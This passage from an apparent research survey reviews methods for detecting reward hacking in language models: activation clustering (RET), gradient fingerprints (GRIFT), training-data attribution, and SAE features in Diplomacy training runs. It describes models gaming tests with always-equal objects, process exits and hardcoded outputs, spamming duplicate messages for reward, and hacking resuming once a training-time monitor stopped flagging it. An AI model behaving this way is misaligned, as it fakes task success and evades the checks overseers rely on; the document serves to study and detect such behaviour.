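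The names a model gives to clusters can mislead. In the maths experiments, the naming model called one cluster "spatial configuration interpretation". But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu pushed the activations of the model under study towards that cluster, its output showed more hesitation, checking and rewording on 30 of 33 prompts, most of which had nothing to do with geometry. Elsewhere they described the cluster as one for resolving ambiguity, which fits its effect better than the name.

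### How well the groups matched the hacking labels

To measure the match, Ustaomeroglu and Qu counted a group as hack-associated if it contained at least 200 labelled tokens from the validation responses and more than half of those were labelled as hacking. Two of the 12 groups qualified. On the test responses, these two groups contained 93.3% of all hacking tokens, and 72.0% of the labelled tokens in them were hacking. For every 1,000 hacking tokens, then, the two groups contained 933, along with about 363 labelled tokens that were not hacking ($933 / 0.72 - 933 \approx 363$).

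Hacking tokens made up 8.4% of the labelled test tokens, but their share of the two groups was more than eight times as high. About 3% of the roughly 828,000 non-hacking tokens also fell into these groups.

The researchers repeated the procedure with two encoders that had also learned from labels on the synthetic text. One was trained to indicate in the first of its 128 numbers whether a token was part of a hack. The other was trained to also indicate the type of exploit in three more numbers. The clustering and naming still used no labels.

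| Labels used to train the encoder | Hacking tokens caught | Hacking share of the groups' labelled tokens | For every 1,000 hacking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 72.0% | 933 caught, with 363 others |
| Hacking or not | 98.5% | 81.1% | 985 caught, with 230 others |
| Hacking and exploit type | 96.9% | 87.1% | 969 caught, with 144 others |

Labels mainly made the groups purer. The most detailed labels cut the number of unrelated tokens by 60%, but caught only 36 more hacking tokens per 1,000 than no labels. Labels also changed how the groups were organised. Without labels, planning an equality bypass and planning a process exit had separate clusters within one group for deliberation. With labels for hacking, planning and code shared a group that the naming model called "evaluation hacking". With labels for exploit type, the equality bypass and the process exit each had a group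 containing both the reasoning and the code. An analyst counting the different exploits a model uses would therefore get different answers from the three sets of groups.

All these figures count tokens, so longer exploits count for more. The hacked test responses contained about 274 hacking tokens each on average. An object that equals everything takes a whole class definition, for which the prompt recommends overriding around ten methods, while a process exit takes one line. A group could therefore miss every process exit in the submitted code and lose very little of its score. The figures also do not show how many of the 278 hacked responses, or how many honest ones, contained any tokens from these groups. Somebody deciding which responses to read would need those counts.

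### The shift before the first annotated token

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also examined when the label-free macrostates move towards hacking. For each token they compared the similarity to the nearest hack-associated cluster centre with the similarity to the nearest other centre:

$$a_t = \max_{k\in\mathcal{H}} \cos(\tilde z_t, c_k) - \max_{k\notin\mathcal{H}} \cos(\tilde z_t, c_k),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of clusters in the two hack-associated groups and $c_k$ is the centre of cluster $k$. If the two similarities are 0.5 and 0.7, then $a_t = -0.2$; if they later become 0.8 and 0.6, $a_t = 0.2$. The researchers lined up the 278 hacked responses at the first token annotated as hacking and averaged $a_t$ at each position. The average rose before that token. It also rose in the 205 responses that had at least 400 tokens before the annotation, so the rise does not come from short responses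 entering the average late.

The timing of the annotations may explain much of the rise, so the rise does not establish that a hack can be detected from the activations before the model starts to write about it. The annotations leave out passages that merely consider an exploit, but those passages count in the average and can come before the annotated ones. The researchers also excluded a tenth of the length at each end of every hacking passage, so a 300-token passage begins 30 tokens before its first annotated token. They acknowledge that the earlier positions can already contain discussion of exploits. A gradual rise in the average could also come from sudden jumps at different times in different responses. The analysis covers only hacked responses, so it does not show how often the same rise occurs when a model considers an exploit and then solves the problem honestly.

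### What RET did with labels

The strongest results in the November study come from the encoder trained with hacking labels. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the first number in the encoder's output as a monitor, without retraining the encoder on the later model's text. The monitor reached an AUC of 0.995 for individual tokens and 0.997 for whole responses, and it flagged all 278 hacked responses. It outperformed a linear probe trained on the same synthetic text.

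They also used the monitor for steering. Whenever a token's score exceeded 0.5, they moved the activation in three steps, each in the direction that lowered the score fastest. At the main setting, each step was a third as long as a typical activation. On 64 problems, this reduced the number of hacked responses from 24 to none. All 12 honest solutions that had passed the tests still passed, and there were two new ones, but more responses ended without an answer.

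A third experiment repeated the reinforcement learning, this time using the monitor to penalize hacking. Each flagged token lost four points of reward, and a heavily flagged response lost its bonus for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, even at twice the original training length, and the model passed more tests legitimately than it did without the monitor. A linear probe used in the same way did about equally well. Adding the monitor's score directly to the training loss was less reliable. When this was done with the main monitor, hacking eventually returned in all three runs. By the end of training, the monitor no longer flagged known hacking responses when they were run through the model. Its scores still ranked hacking tokens above others with an AUC of at least 0.992, but they had fallen below the alarm threshold.

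These experiments show that RET macrostates can carry very precise information about hacking. They don't test whether the macrostates can reveal unanticipated hacking, because the researchers knew the three exploits and had described them to the model that wrote the training text.

### Would the clusters have revealed an unknown exploit?

The encoder trained without labels learned from the same synthetic text. Of the 1,035 imitation responses that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, 534 carried out one of the three exploits and another 247 considered one and rejected it. Three quarters of the encoder's training text therefore involved the exploits that it later appeared to discover. An encoder trained to predict how such text continues will probably learn to distinguish planning an exploit from solving the problem. Nobody could have written those examples for an exploit that nobody knew about. The researchers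 who designed the instructions for the synthetic text had also read some of the later model's responses.

A stricter test would leave one exploit out of both the synthetic text and the prompt, then check whether it still forms its own cluster. None of the studies reported here has done this with RET. The earlier work on maths problems shows that an encoder can find recognisable phases of reasoning in text not written for that purpose, but those were ordinary phases such as setting up a problem or checking a result.

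The exploits were also unusually easy to spot in the text. The model had read a description of each one in the prompt and often used the same words when it decided to cheat, so a keyword search might have found many of the same passages. Chen and colleagues addressed this concern by also clustering the raw pictures for comparison. The November study compares three RET encoders only with each other, not with clustering of the raw activations or the text, so it is unclear how much of the 93.3% depends on RET.

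The researchers also used labels after the clustering. They selected the two groups behind the 93.3% and 72.0% figures because those groups contained mostly hacking in the validation data. Someone without labels would have to select them from their names and excerpts. That seems feasible with 12 groups and 64 clusters to read, and excerpts about an object that equals everything would probably stand out to anyone who knows how the tests work. But the figures don't measure how likely someone is to find the groups this way.

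Half of the test responses were hacked (278 of 553), and the researchers split the data so that all three parts had about the same share. K-means therefore had plenty of hacking to form clusters from. If hacking tokens were a hundred times rarer and everything else stayed the same, the two groups would catch about 712 of 763 hacking tokens but would still contain nearly 27,700 others, so their hacking share would fall from 72.0% to 2.5%. No group would then pass the researchers' test for being hack-associated. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that k-means would still place its centres where it did when hacking was common.

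A rare exploit may be easier to find as an outlier than as a cluster. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that reward-hacked responses lie far from the responses a model gave before reinforcement learning. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (v-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the earlier responses and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary in each direction. In one dimension, a response 6 units from an average with a standard deviation of 2 has a distance of 3. This doesn't require the hacked responses to resemble each other or to be numerous. But the vectors come from a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, which had already learned from preference data which differences matter. An honest response that is merely unusual could also be far from the average.

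A further doubt is that the RET groups mixed exploits with legitimate work. One hack-associated group was broadly about how the answer would be evaluated, and it included both planning exploits and legitimate checks of the output format. In one response, the model's reasoning about formatting fell into this group, but the model then wrote honest code for the discriminant of a quadratic. The code for process exits fell into a group for writing final answers, together with ordinary solutions. Planning a process exit had its own cluster, so an analyst could still find the exploit when the model reasoned about it openly. If the model had written the line without comment, the groups might not have distinguished it from any other short answer.

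One case comes close to a test on an unlisted exploit. The model reasoned about ignoring the input and returned a fixed answer, which is not one of the three exploits listed in the prompt. Its code also fell into the final-answer group. This is only one of five responses that Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose as illustrations, so it is weak evidence of how often such code would go unnoticed. Something similar happened in the steering experiments, even though they used labels. Under stronger steering, a separate judge found none of the described exploits in one solution, but that solution ignored the input and passed by using a counter to return prepared strings in the order of the tests.

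The groups also vary between runs. On the maths problems, Ustaomeroglu and Qu refitted the clusters with identical settings, and the normalised mutual information between the old and new groups was 0.637. When they retrained the encoder as well, it fell to between 0.53 and 0.56. The hacking groups come from a single run of the encoder training and clustering, so a second run might well divide exploit planning and format checking differently.

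Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test the label-free encoder for monitoring, steering or guiding training, and they list all three as open questions. Their earlier results on sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth) suggest that it would do worse than the version trained with labels. Early in a response, the label-free macrostates predicted sycophancy better than chance, but less well than macrostates trained with sycophancy labels.

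## Clustering gradients and training-data effects

Clustering activations groups texts by what a model computes while it produces them. Researchers have also used gradients to group texts by what the model would learn from them. A text's gradient lists, for each model weight, how fast the model's loss on that text changes as that weight increases.

### Why gradients might separate behaviours

The loss on a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

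$$\mathcal{L}(y \mid x;\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. It is large when the model finds the response improbable. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of two responses, a small training step of size $\eta$ on the first response changes the loss on the second by about $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$. With $g_1 = (1,2)$, $g_2 = (2,1)$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the loss on the second response falls by 0.04. With $g_2 = (2,-1)$ it does not change. Responses with similar gradients would therefore teach the model similar things.

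A gradient also contains information that an activation lacks. When a weight matrix multiplies an activation $h$, its gradient for that token is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is $(\delta_1 \cdot \delta_2)(h_1 \cdot h_2)$. Two tokens with identical activations can therefore have perpendicular gradients, if $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are perpendicular.

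*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) used gradients to look for separate skills in a language model with 19 million parameters. It sorted 10,000 tokens that the model predicted confidently and correctly into 400 clusters. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a coherent reason, but one contained different numbers that each continued a sequence. The method assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, which is probably unrealistic, and it required too much compute to run on larger models.

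*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) gives a clearer case of gradients revealing something a simpler measure missed. A small model learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering examples by how their loss fell during training separated the digits of the answer but not carrying, and at most 51% of any cluster involved a carry. Splitting the loss changes along directions derived from gradients did reveal carrying.

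### How Gradient Fingerprint works

In April 2026 Wang and colleagues applied gradient clustering to reward hacking with a method called Gradient Fingerprint (GRIFT). A gradient has one value for each of a language model's billions of weights, so most of the method consists of compressing it.

It attaches adapters to the attention weights in the five layers that change the activations most, and takes gradients only for these adapters. An adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product adds to a large weight matrix. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, the adapter size used here has 128,000 numbers instead of 4 million. Finally, a fixed random matrix $M$ compresses the adapter gradient $\tilde g$ to 1,024 numbers, and the method scales the result to length one:

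$$F = \frac{M\tilde g}{\lVert M\tilde g \rVert_2}.$$

Random compression roughly preserves the angles between vectors, with typical errors in cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.03$. Scaling keeps only the gradient's direction.

K-means then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and a judge, GPT-5.3, labels the 16 responses nearest each centre. The cluster with the larger share of "not hacking" labels becomes the honest cluster, and the other becomes the hacking cluster. Because this comparison is relative, there is always a hacking cluster, even if the model has never hacked.

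Each response gets the score

$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+} + e^{-d^-}},$$

where $d^+$ is its squared distance from the honest centre and $d^-$ its squared distance from the hacking centre. A response with $d^+ = 1.2$ and $d^- = 0.4$ scores 0.69. A higher score therefore means that hacking is more likely. In their introduction Wang and colleagues describe the score the other way round, as higher for honest responses, but their explanation beside the formula agrees with the formula, so the introduction is probably a slip.

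The method is slow, taking a reported average of 2.8 minutes per response, compared with 10.2 minutes without layer selection and 120 minutes with gradients for every weight. At 2.8 minutes each, processing 10,000 responses one after another would take almost 20 days.

### How well it detected hacking

Wang and colleagues compared GRIFT with two other methods. In the first, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters (32 billion for code) reads each response and judges whether it is a hack. The second, from Wang, Joshi and colleagues, cuts off a model's reasoning at various points, forces it to answer, and measures how early it can obtain the reward. A model that copies a leaked answer can usually obtain the reward almost immediately, however long its written derivation.

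The results are F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged responses that are true cases) and recall $R$ (the share of true cases that are flagged) as $2PR/(P+R)$. A precision of 75% and a recall of 86% give an F1 of 80%.

| Task | GRIFT | Cutting off the reasoning | Judge reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
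| Mathematics, early checkpoints | 76–77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

The early mathematics checkpoints matter most for monitoring, because hacking was not yet dominant and someone could still have intervened. But the judge is a fairly weak baseline. GRIFT used GPT-5.3, a much stronger model, though only for 32 responses per checkpoint. Having GPT-5.3 read every response would have been a fairer comparison, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is not the best that prompting can achieve.

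GPT-5.3 would also have made mistakes, since it leaned towards "not hacking". On code, it judged 94% to 100% of the examples it read from the supposedly honest cluster to be "not hacking", but according to the swapped-hint test, only 55% to 59% of that cluster was honest. Part of the gap may be because GPT-5.3 read only examples near the cluster's centre. It still ranked the two clusters correctly at every checkpoint, which is all the method requires.

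On mathematics, F1 fell to 16% at step 20, when 92% of responses were hacks and k-means still tended to produce more even groups. Wang and colleagues do not specify whether F1 is for finding hacks or honest responses, which matters a lot when one kind is rare. At 92% hacking, labelling responses at random would give an F1 of about 65% for hacks and 14% for honest responses, so the 16% looks more like a score for finding honest responses. Because this is uncertain, the gaps between methods are more informative than the absolute scores.

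One of those comparisons helps in judging whether gradients are worth computing. On mathematics, clustering gradients gave F1 scores of 77%, 76% and 67% at steps 5, 10 and 15. Clustering hidden states from the same five layers gave 65%, 66% and 61%, and clustering embeddings of the text gave 58%, 58% and 50%. Gradients scored highest, but hidden states achieved much of the same performance, and the gap between them narrowed from 12 points at step 5 to 6 points at step 15.

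A supervised linear classifier trained on the same hidden states scored only about 49%. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that a linear classifier cannot detect this hacking, but the boundary between two k-means clusters is itself linear, so a linear classifier could reproduce the clustering that scored 66%. The poor result is probably due to how they trained or tested the classifier.

### Two clusters and many behaviours

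GRIFT uses k-means to split the fingerprints into only two clusters, divided where they differ most. Each of the tasks had one main loophole, so this split could correspond to hacking. If a model used several unrelated exploits, k-means might put them all in one cluster, or it might separate one distinctive exploit from everything else, including the other exploits. An analyst who read 16 examples could then see one exploit and miss the rest.

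Something like this may have begun to happen on the logic problems. A two-dimensional map of the fingerprints showed roughly two groups at step 10 and a third by step 25, while F1 fell from 83% to 77%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to forcing three groups into two clusters. They do not identify the third group, which would be the obvious one to read when looking for unknown exploits.

Increasing the number of clusters did not improve F1. On mathematics at step 10, it fell from 75% with two clusters to 72% with three and 63% with four. But F1 here measures only how well the clusters separate hacking from honest responses, not whether they separate one exploit from another. A different algorithm, a Gaussian mixture model, scored 76% with four clusters, so using more clusters does not necessarily lower F1.

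On the logic problems, GPT-5 labelled a correct answer as a hack if the reasoning contained any error that could have changed the answer. This would include answers a model reached by luck after an honest mistake. The two clusters may therefore reflect the difference between sound and faulty reasoning more than any decision to exploit the answer format.

Two clusters can still be enough to find an exploit if one exploit dominates. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, about a quarter of which contained the answer disguised as a question ID. They used k-means to split the responses by how early the model could obtain the reward, then prompted a language model to compare the two groups and suggest loopholes, and it identified the question ID. The same procedure did not reveal the loophole when they grouped the responses by a judge's verdicts on the text. The loophole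 was artificial, but the model comparing the groups had to work out what it was, whereas GRIFT's judge did not.

### What else a gradient can reflect

Gradients can also differ for reasons unrelated to the behaviour of interest. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested this by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a warm-up on ten examples, Nautiyal trained the model with reinforcement learning, giving a bonus to some early attempts that contained the response. Nautiyal then checked whether gradients could identify the attempts that had received the bonus.

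Much of the apparent success came from the size of the gradients. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, with no information about the behaviour, matched or beat the best targeted method in two of three training runs. This is because the training algorithm compares attempts at the same prompt, so a group with identical rewards provides no training signal. Giving some attempts a bonus makes the rewards differ, which produces larger gradients whatever behaviour the bonus is for.

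GRIFT avoids this problem by scaling every fingerprint to length one. Wang and colleagues also found no clear difference between hacked and honest responses in average length or gradient size. However, they did not check how probable each response was under the model, which mattered in the frobnitz experiments. Once a model almost always produces a behaviour, responses without it become improbable, so probability alone can identify them. In one comparison, average token probability reached an AUC of 0.724, while the best version of gradient direction reached 0.669.

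Probability affects the direction of a fingerprint as well as its size. If a model assigns probability $p$ to a token, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's output score is $-(1-p)$. Other things being equal, a token with $p = 0.5$ has 50 times the effect of one with $p = 0.99$, so the least expected tokens dominate the fingerprint. This could make a short exploit easier to detect while it is still unusual for the model, but harder once the model produces it routinely.

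After Nautiyal controlled for probability, the AUC for gradient direction was 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 in three runs with identical settings. On fresh responses from the second run's model, the AUC fell from 0.624 to 0.526, close to chance. The GRIFT experiments repeated k-means with four random seeds, which tests whether the clustering is stable but not whether another training run would give the same result. Nautiyal ranked attempts instead of clustering them, and used a small model and a single planted word, so the findings may not carry over. Any gradient-clustering study could still control for probability, repeat the training run and test on fresh responses.

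The only consistent signal came from gradients for the "QZXBT" tokens alone, which pointed partly in the same direction as a reference gradient for the behaviour in all three runs. Gradients for whole responses did not reliably identify the behaviour, because the rest of the response dilutes the signal, as it does when activations are averaged. This is a reason to cluster gradients computed on short passages rather than on whole responses.

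### Matching behaviours to training examples

In the OLMo 2 7B study mentioned earlier, published by Goodfire in February 2026, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri clustered the similarities between a model's new behaviours and the examples it learned from. The model was trained on pairs of accepted and rejected responses using direct preference optimisation (DPO).

After DPO, the model often complied with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. It always refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied in 95% of attempts when the prompt added "no more than 50 words". This was a side effect of training on examples that favoured compliance over refusal. It was not reward hacking, because the model had not exploited a flaw in a scoring system.

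Xiao and Aranguri represented each change in behaviour by a vector $b_i$ and each training example by a vector $d_j$:

$$b_i = \bar h(\text{response after DPO}) - \bar h(\text{response before DPO}),$$
$$d_j = \bar h(\text{accepted response}) - \bar h(\text{rejected response}).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation over a response, always computed with the pre-DPO model. The cosine similarity between $b_i$ and $d_j$ indicates whether an example pushes towards the new behaviour. If $b_i = (3,4)$, an example with $d_j = (4,3)$ has a similarity of 0.96. Swapping its accepted and rejected responses changes the similarity to $-0.96$.

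Although these vectors come from activations, they approximate what a gradient method would measure. *Concept Influence* gives a theoretical argument that simple attribution with probes is a first-order approximation of its own method, which estimates how training examples affect a chosen direction. The activation version needs much less compute because it doesn't use gradients.

The researchers calculated a grid of similarities between random test prompts and random training examples. They then reordered the rows and columns with Ward's method, which starts with every item in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the total squared distance from group centres. Some of the resulting clusters captured harmless changes, such as different formatting and longer greetings. Two contained harmful requests that the model had refused before DPO and answered afterwards.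 The training examples associated with one of these two clusters favoured compliance, while those associated with the other favoured refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned.

The clusters showed that the model had become more willing to comply with harmful requests, but not that formatting instructions were the trigger, because they mixed requests with and without such instructions. Xiao and Aranguri had already found the trigger while looking at prompts from a public collection of conversations, and they do not claim that clustering alone would have rediscovered it.

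A follow-up from June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, comes closer to finding something nobody would have looked for. Before any training, it groups preference data by the concepts a model represents while reading them. Among about 260,000 pairs in the Dolci dataset, one cluster consisted of requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The accepted responses included the scene, and the rejected ones were refusals. After DPO, the model readily wrote such stories. As a test, the researchers also planted references to goblins in the data, and the method found them. Training on that data made the model mention goblins in about half its responses.

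### Retraining as a causal check

Similar vectors do not prove that particular examples caused a behaviour. A strong test is to change those examples, retrain from the same starting point, and see whether the behaviour changes more than it would after an equally large random change.

Xiao and Aranguri did this for compliance with harmful requests. To choose the examples, they averaged the behaviour vectors for 150 prompts known to trigger compliance and ranked all 378,000 training examples by similarity to the average, rather than using the clusters. Removing the top 30,000 produced the 63% reduction mentioned earlier. Keeping those examples but swapping their accepted and rejected labels cut harmful responses by 78%, with a small loss of mathematical ability. Removing all examples involving four of the 20 models that had written the data cut harmful responses by 84%.

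Goodfire also ranked the examples with a gradient method, which worked better than the activation method when removing the fewest examples but worse when removing 30,000, and cost about ten times as much to run. The result at 30,000 is the reverse of GRIFT's on mathematics, where gradients worked better than hidden states. One possible reason is that Goodfire's activation method subtracts the activations for one response from those for another response to the same prompt, which removes much of the topic. GRIFT's hidden-state comparison did not do this.

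Varying the number of examples makes the test more informative. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that the model Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this to about 250 training examples that correctly rejected false claims in the same format, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. They found that training on fewer of these examples, or adding examples that accepted true claims, made models less likely to reject true facts.

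Removing examples can fail to remove a behaviour even when the training data caused it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often models abandon a correct answer when a user objects. In OLMo 3 7B, DPO raised the rate from 12% to 32%. Removing up to 60,000 examples with Xiao and Aranguri's method had little effect, but the rate depended strongly on which model had written the accepted responses. Training on one part of the data produced a rate of 35% with the original labels and 0.6% with all the labels reversed. The cause was spread thinly across the data, so there was probably no small cluster of examples to find.

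Retraining is harder to interpret in reinforcement learning because the model produces its own training data. Removing an exploit from one step changes the model, and therefore every later attempt. Retraining can still work in a controlled setting. In an earlier version of the frobnitz experiment, Nautiyal retrained without the attempts that had received the bonus, and the planted response became 35, 15 and 30 percentage points less common in three runs. Removing the same number of other attempts had no effect.

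Wang and colleagues tried a more practical version with GRIFT. They took a model that had only partly learned to hack, sampled new responses with correct answers, discarded those that GRIFT classified as hacks, and trained on the rest. Accuracy without the loophole reached 37.1% on mathematics and 23.3% on code, compared with 32.0% and 15.9% after training on a random selection. Models trained without any loophole reached 48.4% on mathematics and 36.5% on code. The clusters therefore contained enough information about hacking to improve training, but a developer would still have to read the discarded responses to find out which loophole to fix.

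## Decomposing activations into features and following them through training

K-means puts each passage or response in exactly one group, while an SAE can describe it with many features, because several directions can be present in one activation. Twelve features that can each be on or off allow $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ descriptions of a passage, compared with 12 for twelve groups. This matters when a model does two things in one passage. In the RET experiments, planning an exploit and checking the output format fell into the same group. An SAE with a feature for each could show that both were present, and an analyst could follow one through training without the other.

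An analyst could read all 12 groups, but a large SAE has hundreds of thousands of features, so the analyst has to choose which ones to read.

SAEs have a mixed record on simpler tasks. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) discusses an evaluation on 113 text classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, in which classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained on the activations themselves. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are still well suited to finding concepts that nobody specified in advance, because they produce a list of candidates to search. These "unknown" concepts can be familiar ones. A researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks on headlines. Similarly, a developer may not know that training has taught a model to send repeated messages.

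### Finding what changed in a Diplomacy run

In February 2026 Yan and colleagues used an SAE to look for changes in behaviour during their Diplomacy training runs. They trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, which played by calling tools to send messages to other players, write diary entries, submit orders and end a phase of the game. The model earned 1 point for each supply centre (a territory that counts towards winning) it gained, lost 1 point for each it lost, and earned a bonus of 0.2 for every centre above its starting number. It also earned 0.02 for each message it sent during movement phases.

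The SAE came from Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, and had about 262,000 features for a middle layer of the 27-billion-parameter version. Yan and colleagues ran the Qwen3 model's trajectories through Gemma 3 as text and recorded which features became active. They never examined the activations of the Qwen3 model they had trained, so the features work as tags for the text. If a feature for ultimatums is active, the text contains something that Gemma 3 represents as an ultimatum, but the Qwen3 model may have represented it differently while writing. This approach needs no access to the trained model's weights, but it is as much text analysis as a study of model internals.

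The researchers kept up to 100 of the most active features for each token, about 6 billion values in all, and pooled them to give each feature one value per trajectory. They then measured how that value changed with the training step. One of their measures was the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of trajectories and $d_i$ is the difference between a trajectory's rank by feature value and its rank by training step. If a feature has the values 2, 3, 5, 4 and 9 in trajectories from five successive steps, only two neighbouring ranks are swapped, and $\rho = 0.9$.

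Each feature received eight scores, one for each combination of four pooling methods and two kinds of correlation. This gave about two million scores in total, so some will be high by chance. Around 60% of the features correlated positively with the training step, so a small positive correlation is weak evidence of a learned behaviour.

A language model then described each high-scoring feature, using texts on which the feature was active, and rated its usefulness for understanding the agent from 1 to 5. It was instructed to reserve a 5 for features that revealed bugs in the environment, failures or significant learned behaviour, and a 1 for features that only reflected formatting. The researchers dropped features rated below 3. Nobody labelled any trajectory as hacking, but this filter depends on a prior judgement about what is worth finding. The automatic descriptions also need checking,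 because randomised baselines can score about as well on the usual measures of description quality.

Many of the remaining features meant little on their own, so Yan and colleagues had a language model group those with similar meanings and the same direction of change, then write a hypothesis for each group. They call this step Meta-Autointerp. One group contained four features for Napoleonic language. The agent, which played France, increasingly adopted an imperial persona, and references to empire and royal titles rose sharply at step 13. Other groups covered ultimatums, switching to foreign languages, and corrupted text.

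For comparison, the researchers looked for changes without an SAE. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortened each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000 and summarised each batch. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed 14 hypotheses from these summaries, mostly about broader strategy, such as more aggressive moves against Germany or fewer early eliminations.

### Duplicate messages and duplicate diary entries

One SAE feature was active when the agent sent duplicate messages, which became more frequent late in the successful run. This is reward hacking, because a repeated message earns the messaging bonus but adds nothing to the negotiation. Fifty messages earned as much as the basic reward for capturing a supply centre. Yan and colleagues were not surprised by the behaviour, since their reward function rewarded sending messages.

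While investigating these messages manually, the researchers were surprised to find that the agent had also started to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A second SAE feature tracked the diary entries, and its activity correlated strongly with that of the first. The researchers then searched the text with regular expressions and confirmed that both kinds of duplicate had become more common.

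Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spill over into similar actions that earn no reward. This is plausible, since sending a message and writing a diary entry are both tool calls containing text. But the model may have become more repetitive in general, and the same analysis found that corrupted text also became more common. A training run without the message bonus would help distinguish these explanations, because duplicate diary entries should become much rarer if the bonus caused them. The researchers acknowledge that they left causal relationships largely untested.

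The SAE played a fairly modest part in this discovery. It drew attention to the duplicate messages, which anyone reading the reward function might have predicted, while people found the duplicate diary entries. Those entries were not reward hacking, because they did not raise the reward. Counting duplicates does not require an SAE once somebody suspects them, but the SAE provided a reason to count them, which is useful when there are 6,400 trajectories of around 50,000 tokens each.

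### Whether the hypotheses helped anyone

Yan and colleagues tested their hypotheses more thoroughly than most work of this kind. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers then tested whether a hypothesis helped a judge tell which of two 250-token excerpts came from the first five batches and which came from the last five. The judge did this once without the hypothesis and once with it. Finally, 32 volunteers did a similar task.

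| Source of the hypothesis | Rated helpful by developers | Significantly helped judges | Readers did better than the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of SAE features | 85% | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |
| Single SAE features | 63% | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| Summaries by language models | 90% | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |

The developers liked the summariser's hypotheses best, but these did worst in both practical tests. One reason may be that they describe long-term strategy, which is hard to see in 250 tokens. Even so, the result is a reason not to judge a description by whether it seems helpful.

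The judge results use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs of excerpts where the hypothesis changed whether the answer was right. If a hypothesis corrects 12 wrong answers and makes 2 right ones wrong, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time.

However, the choice of excerpts made this test easier than it sounds. When the hypothesis was that a behaviour increased, the researchers took the late excerpt from text where the feature was active and the early one at random. A judge could then do well by picking whichever excerpt showed the behaviour, even if it had been just as common early in training. When the researchers drew both excerpts at random, the average gain in accuracy was almost the same (7 points instead of 8 for SAE features), which suggests that the choice of excerpts had little effect on the result. But the average gain is much smaller than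 the gains of around 50 points for the best feature groups in the main test.

The results for human readers are much less certain. The volunteers gave 277 answers about 18 hypotheses, and if this total includes answers given without a hypothesis, each hypothesis was tested with only about eight answers. Accuracy ranged from 100% for a hypothesis about claiming spheres of influence to 0% for one about the agent having less trouble submitting orders. The published gains are all measured against a single baseline of 48%, so a hypothesis that was tested on easy excerpts would look more helpful than it was. Some excerpts didn't contain the behaviour the hypothesis described, which may explain why the hypothesis about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 points. None of the 12 feature groups in this test concerned duplicate messages, so the test does not directly support the reward-hacking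 finding.

The researchers also added ten of the hypotheses, with examples, to an untrained model's instructions, and its average score rose 14%, from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a p-value of 0.006, but their test statistic of 2.91 fits 20 games in each condition, and the study describes ten. With ten, the same averages and spreads give a statistic of about 2.06 and a p-value slightly above 0.05. The experiment tests whether the discovered behaviours help a model play well, and a behaviour that does is probably a legitimate skill.

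### A difference between runs before the rewards diverged

The second Diplomacy run failed to improve, and SAE features distinguished it from the successful run before the rewards did. At each step, Yan and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 features to identify which run a trajectory came from. Its AUC exceeded 0.8 from step 6, while the reward curves did not separate until step 9. One feature accounted for most of the difference, and it was active when the agent correctly called the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful run learned to make this call correctly.

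This gives a concrete explanation for the failure as well as an earlier sign of it. The classifier found a difference between the two runs, but with only one run of each kind, it is unclear whether the same feature would predict failure in a third. Any two training runs are likely to differ, and the researchers already knew which one had failed. A developer who thought to count calls to that tool might have seen the same difference. Both runs also used the same game and model, and none of the studies reported here has tested whether the method works as well on coding tasks, where much of the known reward hacking occurs.

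### Features in the trained model's own activations

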